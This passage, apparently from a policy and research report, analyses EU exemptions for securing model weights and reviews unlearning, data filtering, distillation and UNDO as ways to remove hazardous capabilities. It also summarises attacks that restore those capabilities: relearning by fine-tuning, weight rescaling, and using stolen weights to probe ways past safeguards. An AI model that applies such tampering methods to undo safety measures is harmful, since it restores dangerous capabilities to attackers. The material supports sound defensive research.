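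The sixtyfold rate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher examined how quickly later developers could match an existing model, including improvements made after the main training run, and estimated a rate of 16 to 60 times a year. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

GPT-4 provides a rough check on these rates. It came out in March 2023 and reportedly cost $78 million to train. If the cost of matching it fell threefold each year, it would be about $1.4 million by November 2026. If the cost fell sixtyfold each year, it would be less than $30, which is absurd. The sixtyfold rate might describe a short period of catching up, but it would mislead a developer predicting costs several years ahead.

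The estimates based on computation also leave out much of what a project costs. A newcomer has to pay staff, collect data and run experiments that fail, and may not know the most efficient methods. But someone who wants only one dangerous capability could train an open-weight model further on specialist material instead of reproducing the whole model, perhaps for a tiny fraction of the original cost. A threshold based on the price of a complete training run could therefore be far too high for some capabilities.

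Because of open-weight releases, a group that wants a model usually doesn't have to wait until it can afford to train one. If training costs fall threefold each year, a $100 million model would still cost about $58 million to re-create after six months. Few criminal groups could afford that, but by then a well-funded company may have trained an equivalent model and published its weights. The cost of re-creation matters when nobody has published an equivalent, for example because open-weight developers have deliberately left out the capability in question.

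The right sum also depends on who might steal the model. A cost of $1 million might deter a small group, but even $100 million would not stop a wealthy state. The state might still steal the model to save time.

### What "inferior" could mean

The Code of Practice does not define "inferior", and different interpretations can give opposite results. Suppose that testers score a closed model and two open-weight models from 0 to 100 in three domains:

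| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Open model A | 50 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Open model B | 75 | 35 | 55 | 55 |

If B did not exist, the closed model would still have a lower average than A, so its developer could claim the exemption. But the closed model is much better than A at biology, so someone planning a biological attack would have good reason to steal it. This could easily happen in practice, because a cautious developer might filter dangerous biology out of an open-weight model's training data, leaving the model excellent on average but weak in biology.

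With B available, an attacker can download a better model than the closed one for each domain, using A for cybersecurity and B for biology, but neither open model beats the closed one in all three. If "inferior" means worse than a single public model in every domain, the closed model must stay protected even though stealing it would add little to what an attacker can already do. Comparing the closed model with the best public model in each dangerous domain would better fit the purpose of the exemption, but the Code's phrase "at least one model" suggests a comparison with a single model.

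The Code is more precise about a different exemption, which lets a company avoid independent external evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends on comparable benchmark results and on other characteristics, such as the model's architecture. Under the introductory principles of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Regulators could apply that high standard of evidence to claims of inferiority, but Commitment 6 does not explicitly require it.

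An attacker could fine-tune either model, so testers should also give both the same additional training, within the same attack budget, before comparing them.

### Training computation and distilled models

The US export rule avoided some of the ambiguity of "inferior" by counting training operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security called computation a reasonable proxy for performance because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It said it would consider better measures as they became available.

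Distillation weakens the connection between computation and performance, because a student's training may use far fewer operations than its teacher's. To account for this, if more than a tenth of the student's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the rule required the exporter to add the operations spent generating that data to the student's total. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations spent training it as well.

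This would have covered a powerful student trained with little compute, but it could also have covered a weak one. Suppose a company trains a small model with 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of them on text generated by a closed teacher model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The student's official total would exceed 5 × 10²⁶ even if the student had learned only to summarise legal documents. Unless *N* exceeded that total, the company would need a licence to export a model that might be worse than dozens anyone could download.

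An exporter could not have avoided the extra count by splitting the data among several closed teachers. If the teachers together supplied the data for more than a tenth of the student's training operations, the exporter had to add the training operations of the teacher that had used the most. The export rule depended on training operations, which an exporter could calculate from its records, whereas the EU exemption depends on what the model can currently do, which requires testing. Records are easier to audit, but they do not show how much a student learned.

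### Marginal risk and the next release

Supporters of the relative criterion argue that security should be judged by what it prevents. The best public model may be too dangerous, but securing a weaker one will not reduce that danger.

This argument is weaker when the public model is more expensive or harder for attackers to use than the closed one, as is often the case. A public model may need a rack of expensive processors, whereas a slightly weaker closed model might run on a laptop. Releasing the closed model would then give the capability to more people and make their activity harder to detect, even if the model scored lower on every benchmark. A developer relying on marginal risk therefore has to compare how expensive and difficult the models are to use, as well as their scores.

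Critics also worry that each release makes the next one easier to justify. Bengio and colleagues warn about risk building up over a series of small steps, and their warning applies if the rule tolerates slight improvements. Suppose developers may publish any model that is no more than 3 per cent better than the best public one. After 12 such releases, the best public model could be about 43 per cent better than at the start, even though no single step looked important.

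If models had to be inferior in every dangerous domain to be released, no release could raise the highest public score in any of those domains. A rule based on average scores would allow such increases. In the example with only open model A available, publishing the closed model would raise the best public biology score from 50 to 70. Another developer could then publish a model with a biology score of 85 and a lower overall average than A. The best public biology score could keep rising in this way while every newly released model counted as inferior.

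Even under the strict version, whoever is most willing to publish sets the standard. If one company releases a model that can help people make weapons, other companies can stop guarding models with slightly less of the same ability. Each of these decisions may add little risk, but together they make it harder to reverse course. If a government persuaded hosting sites to remove the first model, several substitutes might already be in circulation.

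Combining the relative criterion with an absolute limit would address part of this problem. A developer could relax security for a model below a capability threshold as soon as a better one was public. Above the threshold, the developer would also need to show that the model's publication or theft would not make the capability cheaper, easier to use or harder to contain. The developer would keep some protections that turned out to be useless, but another developer's reckless release would not automatically end its precautions.

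### Why thieves may still want weaker weights

In its argument about incentives, the bureau assumes that thieves want only a model's general capability. Some thieves have other reasons to steal weights, and those reasons can remain after a better public model is released.

A commercial rival may want to learn how the developer built the model. The weights can reveal details of its architecture, and comparing several versions might show what changed during training. A closed model that scores slightly below the best public one but costs a tenth as much to run could therefore be very valuable to a rival, though benchmarks that measure only answer quality wouldn't show this.

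Stolen weights can also help an attacker target the developer's current products. With a private copy, the attacker can test ways to bypass the model's safeguards as often as they like, without the developer noticing or banning their account. If the developer's newer models share the same weaknesses, the older weights remain useful long after other models outperform them. The public model doesn't offer this advantage because it comes from a different developer and may respond differently.

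A state may want a model's weights because of where the model is used. If a rival's armed forces or hospitals rely on it, the weights could help the state find inputs that make the system fail. A specialised version may also have learned its owner's confidential material, which would be no less valuable if someone published a more capable general model.

Not all of these motives justify a legal duty to protect weights. A company can usually decide how much to spend on protecting its commercial secrets, since it bears most of the loss if a competitor steals them. The public has a stronger interest when stolen weights would expose the safeguards on a more dangerous model or weaken a system that many people depend on. In those cases, a developer that wants to lift security controls because a comparable model is public would have to show that the public model also provides whatever made the closed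 weights worth stealing.

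## Unlearning, and the difference between hidden and removed capability

A developer that wants to release a dangerous model can try to remove the dangerous capability by unlearning, rather than wait until someone else publishes a better model. Unlearning takes relatively little compute because it needs only a short period of further training.

A model can stop displaying a capability without losing it. The weights may still contain knowledge that ordinary questions don't bring out but a little more training does. Hiding a capability therefore gives little protection against someone who holds the weights, so any rule that lets weights leave security controls after unlearning has to distinguish hidden capabilities from removed ones.

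### Three unlearning algorithms

Unlearning algorithms use two collections of text. The forget set covers the unwanted subject, and the retain set covers what the model should still be able to do. A loss function scores the model on both, and training adjusts the weights to lower the score. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested three algorithms that represent the main approaches.

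Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and its ordinary loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.7 if the model gave that token a 50 per cent chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1 per cent chance. If *F* is the average loss on the forget set and *R* the average loss on the retain set, gradient difference minimises

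*L* = *R* − *F*.

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while *R* keeps it good at everything else. But *F* has no upper limit, because a probability can always get smaller, so training for too long can damage the rest of the model.

Entropy maximisation gives the model a definite target. When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes it to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. The loss is

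*L* = *R* + *U*,

where *U* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's predictions and an even spread. Once the model is guessing blindly, *U* is zero and the algorithm has nothing to gain by going further.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal processing instead of its predictions. Each layer of a model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU picks a random direction and minimises

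*L* = *M* + *P*,

where *M* is the mean squared distance between the activations on forget text and the random target, and *P* is the mean squared distance between the new and original activations on retain text. Later layers then receive noise when the subject is forbidden and roughly their usual input when it is not.

All three losses depend on how the model processes text with its current weights, and none measures how quickly further training would reverse the change.

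### The WMDP questions

Testing for real weapons knowledge is hazardous, so researchers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The biology part includes dual-use virology, bioterrorism and the genetic engineering of viruses, and another part covers cybersecurity. The biology questions come with 24,453 documents, which researchers use as a forget set for unlearning and as training material for attacks.

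The questions have four options, so guessing should score 25 per cent. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side.

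Even the improved versions test only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that actual biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. A model that scores poorly on WMDP could still help someone who already has the facts.

### Two models with the same outputs

Unlearning usually aims for a model that behaves like a filtered baseline, one trained from the start without the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a model reaches that goal almost perfectly. They treated Korean as the unwanted capability and English as the one to keep. They trained a model with 100 million parameters (individual weights) on a billion tokens of each language, and a filtered baseline of the same design on the English alone.

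They then trained the bilingual model to copy the baseline's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. Finally, they ran a relearning test, which measures how quickly a capability returns when a model is fine-tuned on the removed material. Over 500 steps of training on Korean text, the bilingual model improved much faster than the filtered baseline. The same happened at every learning rate they tried, and in a second experiment with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the baseline relearned about as slowly as the baseline, which is why some researchers hope to combine unlearning with distillation.

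The experiment shows that no exit criterion based on outputs alone is reliable. The filtered baseline and its bilingual imitator answer alike, so any such criterion that clears the baseline must also clear the imitator, even though the two give an attacker very different starting points. Adding harder questions won't help if both models would answer those identically too.

The match was not perfect, and Lee and colleagues measured it only on the kinds of text they had used for training. An unusual prompt might have exposed the difference, but a developer can't try every prompt on a real model either.

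A mathematical result from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, helps explain why outputs are a poor guide. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. For a small training step, an attacker's gain in the forbidden capability is at most about

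*η* × *S* × *g*,

where *η* is the size of the step, *S* is the greatest rate at which the capability can respond to changes in the weights, and *g* is the size of the part of the gradient that affects the capability. Unlearning lowers the model's current score on forbidden questions, but this does not by itself lower *g*. Li and colleagues construct two models with identical outputs whose gains from one step differ by a factor they can choose.

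### Facts that return without being taught

A relearning test may teach the model what it had forgotten. If someone fine-tunes a model on documents about a virus and it then answers questions about that virus, the answers may have come from the documents. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add enough new information to cast doubt on the claim that unlearning is shallow.

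An earlier experiment had largely avoided this problem. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Any accuracy above chance on the remaining fifth therefore had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

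The test mainly used the open-weight, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts came from the list of events, a general-knowledge exam and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and the results included only models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on the material to be kept. Retraining recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy from before unlearning. For example, a model that had scored 60 per cent on four-option questions would return to at least about 53 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

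Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on invented birthdays that the model had recently learned in fine-tuning. They concluded that tests on recently added facts may overestimate how well unlearning works on facts from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. If a developer shows that unlearning works on planted facts, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would work on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

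They also gave a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights would have been the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

which means that the weights after unlearning, *U*(*θ*), share no information with the answer, *Y*.

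A fact can fade almost completely without meeting this definition. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model, a single number that starts at zero. The first training example pulls the number towards either +1 or −1, and every later example pulls it back towards zero. If each step covers a tenth of the distance, the first example moves the number to +0.1 or −0.1, and 50 more steps bring it to within about 0.0005 of zero. The model's prediction is then practically blank, but the number's sign still shows which example it learned from.

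Some attacks recover unlearned knowledge without supplying any of it, which is further evidence that unlearning hides knowledge. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), unlearning reduced image classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten images to around 50 per cent, and fine-tuning on the retained images alone brought it back to nearly 100 per cent. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50 per cent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for language models, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed.

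Recovery scores can still overstate how much knowledge a model has recovered. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small study, judged only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered WMDP answers to be genuine, because the others came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. But if 40 per cent are genuine, unlearning has left a good deal of the knowledge in the weights.

### Deep Ignorance

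Unlearning tends to leave knowledge in a model, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring it. They removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained new models on the rest.

Their filter had two stages. They used a language model to list key terms from the WMDP biology documents, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. More than 91 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two and were kept. They ran the rest through a small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, and discarded those it labelled unsafe. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model. A stricter and simpler version skipped the classifier and discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data.

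The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one and with models protected by circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the WMDP material without visibly reducing their unrelated abilities.

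The main attack fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models with the existing defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore biological knowledge to the filtered models. The filtered models were less resistant to an attack that manipulated their activations during multiple-choice questions, possibly because the attack improved their guessing.

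Holding out for 10,000 steps is impressive compared with earlier defences, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost less than $140 at $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect suitable training data to be the bigger obstacle, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Difficulty getting data might stop a small group, but a state weapons programme may already have such material.

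A user could also bypass the filtering without fine-tuning, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, because filtering had removed biological facts but not the ability to understand a text. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with the supplied text.

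O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is reasonable when a single abstract answers the question, but less reassuring when a stronger model can combine dozens of papers its user doesn't understand. The experiment could not test the second case because the Deep Ignorance models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size.

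### An independent attack on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, which allowed others to attack them. Rosati and colleagues tried rescaling the weights in a way that leaves a model's outputs unchanged but alters how it responds to training. The rescaling itself requires no data or training. They then fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps, with three runs of each.

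| Model | Accuracy on the attack's training examples | Accuracy on other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training examples and closed more than half the gap on the other examples. Filtering seems to protect the model when testers don't rescale it. Rescaling could also make a model that had seen all the dangerous documents look about as resistant as one that had not. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once testers account for the effect of rescaling.

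The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The attack was about a thirty-fourth as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on examples outside its training. Results varied enough between runs that this gap could be due to chance. The experiment does show that slow relearning is poor evidence of removal unless testers have also tried transformations of this kind, which take little compute.

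Rosati and colleagues also prove more generally that even complete removal of information cannot guarantee slow relearning. They describe a model whose output contains no information about the forbidden task but whose earlier layers still compute features useful for it. One training step restores the capability, because the attacker supplies the missing information and the model can already use it. A developer therefore needs to establish both what an attacker could extract from the weights alone and how much the weights would help an attacker who has outside material.

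### Training models to resist relearning

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a removed capability harder to restore. One approach simulates an attack during unlearning by finding the small change to the weights that would best restore the capability, then training the model to withstand it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a method of this kind matches TAR, an earlier defence that needs much more computation. But O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR as a comparison, partly because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent, so matching it is not a demanding standard.

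Li and colleagues proposed gradient-sealed unlearning in September 2026 to stop later training from instilling a capability, whether or not the model already has it. They briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on forbidden text and record which internal gates (components that control how strongly signals pass through a layer) receive larger inputs as a result. They then train the original model to suppress forbidden answers, keep its normal abilities and push the inputs of those gates well below zero. A gate passes on training signals in proportion to its slope, which is 0.5 at an input of zero but only about −0.03 at −5, so training hardly changes a gate whose input is far enough below zero.

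The seal was partial in practice, because the average slope of the selected gates fell by only about 24 per cent on forbidden text in the model examined most closely. After 125 steps of attack, an undefended model with 7 billion parameters scored 65.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and the sealed one 34.1. But RMU scored 34.8 in the same test, although other researchers had reversed it with ten examples. This suggests that the attack, which lasted only 150 steps in total, was probably too weak to separate strong defences from fragile ones.

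A more serious limit is that sealing can fail when the defender doesn't have the attacker's exact data. In experiments with fictional authors, Li and colleagues measured how readily an attacker could extract the forbidden facts from their largest model, with 9 billion parameters, after training. The score was 90.9 without a defence and 92.9 with sealing when the attacker and defender had different facts about the same authors. Sealing reduced it to 45.1 when the defender had prepared the model with exactly the attacker's data, which a developer can't count on having.

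The most promising recent results come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which suppressed a capability throughout pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi chose medical knowledge as the unwanted subject and filtered out the most medical documents, a fifth of the training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model as good at predicting such text as a model trained on unfiltered data.

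| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 0.47 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

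In the largest model, suppression raised the cost of the attack twentyfold compared with filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. RMU added little at any size. If the trend continued, suppression might become very effective in models hundreds of times larger, but four small models are weak evidence for that prediction.

Two million tokens is also a small amount in absolute terms, roughly the length of 20 books and about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on far more text, but the two results rest on different measures. Predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly, whereas WMDP tests factual knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed models still scored below those trained with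 document filtering, but they ended with about the same scores as those trained with filtering of individual tokens.

Both teams designed the attacks on their own methods, and an obvious next test would be the rescaling that worked on the Deep Ignorance models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make an attack take more effort. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another resistant method but warns against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. It recommends keeping access controls in high-risk settings, so a developer could hardly cite its method as grounds for removing them altogether.

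### Entangled capabilities

Dangerous knowledge is often closely connected to useful knowledge, so removing one can damage the other. Glarou and Jaggi measured this by testing their models on biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep. In the largest model, RMU increased the loss by 4.69 on medical questions and 1.13 on biology questions, a ratio of about four. Suppression during pretraining increased it by 4.09 and 0.59, a ratio of about seven. The ratio for suppression was only about four in the smallest model, so suppression became more selective as the models grew, but it damaged biology at every size.

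Harmful knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge in cybersecurity, because a programmer who finds a flaw in order to repair it uses much of the same knowledge as one who wants to exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. Deeb and Roger's test is little help here because it needs independent facts that nobody could guess. They dropped skill-based questions from WMDP for that reason. A skill such as finding flaws in software draws on general reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model.

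A model's general ability may also restore capabilities that its developer removed. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports signs that a 7-billion-parameter version had learned something about virulence, the severity of disease a virus causes. A simple statistical tool trained on the model's activations for 37 examples predicted influenza virulence 77 per cent better than the same tool applied to a Llama language model.

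That comparison doesn't prove that the filter failed. A model of genetic sequences should outperform a general language model on a genetic task, and a fairer comparison would use an unfiltered version of Evo 2. But a model can plausibly infer properties of excluded viruses from what it has learned about other organisms. Casper and colleagues cite broader research in which language models combined scattered pieces of training data into knowledge that no single document contained. A filter that checks documents one at a time cannot prevent a model from combining information in this way.

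The limited evidence so far suggests that larger models fill such gaps less easily than smaller ones, although the opposite might be expected. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. It is still unclear whether this holds for biological models, and leading language models are far larger than any in that study.

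How broadly a developer filters training data also matters. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing an entire scientific field tends to keep knowledge out of a model more durably than removing a niche topic, presumably because less related material remains from which the missing content could be inferred. The case for lifting security controls would therefore be stronger for a model trained without any virology than for one trained without a few dangerous techniques, but the model without virology would also be much less useful to people developing vaccines.

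## What distillation passes on and what it leaves behind

Filtering training data does not help a developer that already has a dangerous model and wants to release a safer version, because filtering has to happen before training. Distillation might still help. The developer could first unlearn the dangerous capability and then distil the unlearned model into a new one. Unlearning tends to leave knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights, but a student that starts from random weights does not receive them and can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

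Distillation from an unrestricted teacher passes dangerous capabilities to the student, because the teacher still displays them. Whether a distilled model could leave security controls therefore depends on how its developer made it.

### Students of unrestricted teachers

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can train a student to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's written answers and fine-tunes the student on those. Either way, the student mostly learns from the teacher's outputs on the chosen prompts, so it gets better at the subjects those prompts cover, such as contracts or virology.

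A student can also learn things that its training data does not obviously contain. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that students acquired some of their teachers' knowledge of domains missing from the students' own training data. This knowledge was often fragile, and students could lose it when they later learned from other teachers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) showed that open-weight models can gain harmful skills even from the permitted answers of a well-safeguarded teacher. A developer therefore can't rely on harmless-looking training data to show that an unrestricted teacher's student is safe, and has to test the student as it would any new model.

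Small size is not a reliable safeguard either. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful tasks. This improved their performance, especially in biology, but on average they stayed below o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI still warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach its High threshold. The warning applies to small models in general, and distillation from a strong teacher is one way to make them more capable.

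### Unlearning before distillation

Lee and colleagues tested a procedure they call unlearn-and-distil. They took the English and Korean model from their oracle-matching experiment and suppressed its Korean with gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU. They then trained a randomly initialised model of the same design to match the suppressed model's predictions on the original pretraining text. They repeated the procedure with a 300-million-parameter model, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

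The student model in the language experiment trains on a great deal of Korean text. It doesn't learn Korean because it is trained to match the teacher's predictions, which are close to random guesses, rather than to predict the actual next word. Most of the text therefore doesn't need labels. Lee and colleagues used labelled data equal to about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data for the unlearning step and left the rest unsorted, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since O'Brien and colleagues' automatic filter took little compute to run.

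Lee and colleagues then attacked each model with 500 steps of fine-tuning on the removed material, trying ten learning rates and counting the most successful result at each point. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered baseline. The language attack used about 8 million tokens of Korean, which is far less text than the main attack on the Deep Ignorance models used, but nearly 1 per cent of the Korean the original model had learned from.

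The quality of the teacher affects the result. In arithmetic, entropy maximisation left the teacher with 80 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62 and 6.8 per cent, and distillation from that teacher gave weaker protection. *DUET* (2026), a study of unlearning by distillation, describes a worse failure with a teacher unlearned by gradient ascent, which makes a model worse at the unwanted material without protecting the rest of its knowledge. Distilling all of that teacher's behaviour did not remove the unwanted knowledge well, and it passed the damage to the teacher's general knowledge on to the student.

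Korean is also unusually easy to suppress because its alphabet makes it easy to identify, while dangerous biology has no such marker. When Lee and colleagues tried to use the standard WMDP documents, unlearning methods often did well on their training objectives but failed to generalise to the test questions. They suspected that the forget and retain documents differed in too many ways unrelated to the subject, so they used a language model to turn both sets into questions and answers. A developer working with trillions of tokens would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Wherever suppression fails, the teacher's outputs still contain the unwanted knowledge, and the student can learn it from them.

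### UNDO

Training a student from random weights costs roughly as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They calculate each new weight as

new weight = (1 − *α*) × suppressed weight + *α* × *β* × noise.

The suppressed weight is the weight after unlearning, and the noise is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new model. *α* controls how much of the suppressed weight is removed, and *β* controls the size of the noise. If *α* is zero, nothing changes, and if both are 1, the student starts from random weights. Distillation then repairs the student by training it to match the outputs of the undamaged model.

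Suppose a suppressed weight is 0.50, the noise is −0.20, *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × (−0.20) = 0.188. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that *α* usually matters much more than *β*.

But shrinking the weights doesn't by itself destroy any information. If *β* is zero, anyone could divide every weight by 1 − *α* and get the unlearned model back exactly. Any lasting loss of knowledge must happen during the distillation that follows, as training moves the weights to new values, so a short distillation might leave much of the old knowledge in place.

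In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues continued distillation until the student had recovered at least 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the wanted material, or had gone through the pretraining data once. Greater damage made the models more resistant to relearning but slower to repair. An *α* of 0.2 helped noticeably with Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered baseline's resistance with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to retrain a model on filtered data.

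That figure probably overstates the saving, because Lee and colleagues measured computation by counting training steps, and a distillation step also requires running the teacher. If running a model takes one unit of computation, calculating how to adjust its weights takes about two, by a common rule of thumb. An ordinary training step therefore takes three units, and a distillation step with a teacher of the same size takes four. On this estimate, 60 to 80 per cent of the steps would require about 80 to 107 per cent of the computation. A developer that could filter its data automatically might save very little computation by using UNDO.

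The procedure makes more economic sense for a developer already planning to distil its model to reduce running costs, since it would only have to add the unlearning step. However, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that developers often improve distillation by starting the student from weights derived from the teacher. This could carry hidden knowledge into the student, so the developer might have to give up the shortcut and some of the savings.

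### The robustness score

Lee and colleagues measure how close UNDO comes to filtering with a robustness score:

robustness = (UNDO − unlearning only) / (filtered baseline − unlearning only).

Each term is a model's performance on the removed skill after relearning. A score of 0 means that UNDO resists relearning no better than unlearning alone, and a score of 1 means that it matches the filtered baseline.

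Suppose that after the same attack, a model that has only undergone unlearning answers 60 per cent of the forbidden questions correctly, the UNDO model answers 40 per cent and the filtered baseline answers 35 per cent. The score is (40 − 60) / (35 − 60), or 0.8, so UNDO has closed four fifths of the gap between unlearning alone and the filtered baseline.

Suppose a longer attack raises the three results to 80, 75 and 76 per cent. The score is still 0.8, but the UNDO model is only four points worse at the forbidden task than the model that had only undergone unlearning. An exit criterion would therefore need to limit the relearned performance itself and specify the attack budget.

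Even a score of 1 would not prove the weights were safe to publish, because a model that has never had a capability can still acquire it. Li and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model that had never seen certain facts about invented authors and trained it to suppress answers about those authors. They then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same people. When they had used RMU for the suppression, a measure of how much of this new material a user could extract rose from 0.032 to 0.257.

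The score is also awkward to use on a leading model. Calculating it requires a filtered baseline of the same size, and a developer that had trained one could release that model instead. A developer without one would have to estimate the score from smaller models and assume that it held at full size.

### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Lee and colleagues' most realistic experiment tested Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They suppressed the knowledge these questions test with entropy maximisation or RMU, then applied UNDO with *α* at 0.25 and *β* at zero. Their attacks varied the training material, its format and the learning rate, and some shrank the weights slightly before fine-tuning. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration.

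UNDO also made the model less useful. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the UNDO models scored 4.88 per cent lower on average. UNDO offered about the same balance between resistance and general ability as the other methods here, though it had clearly beaten them in the Korean and arithmetic experiments.

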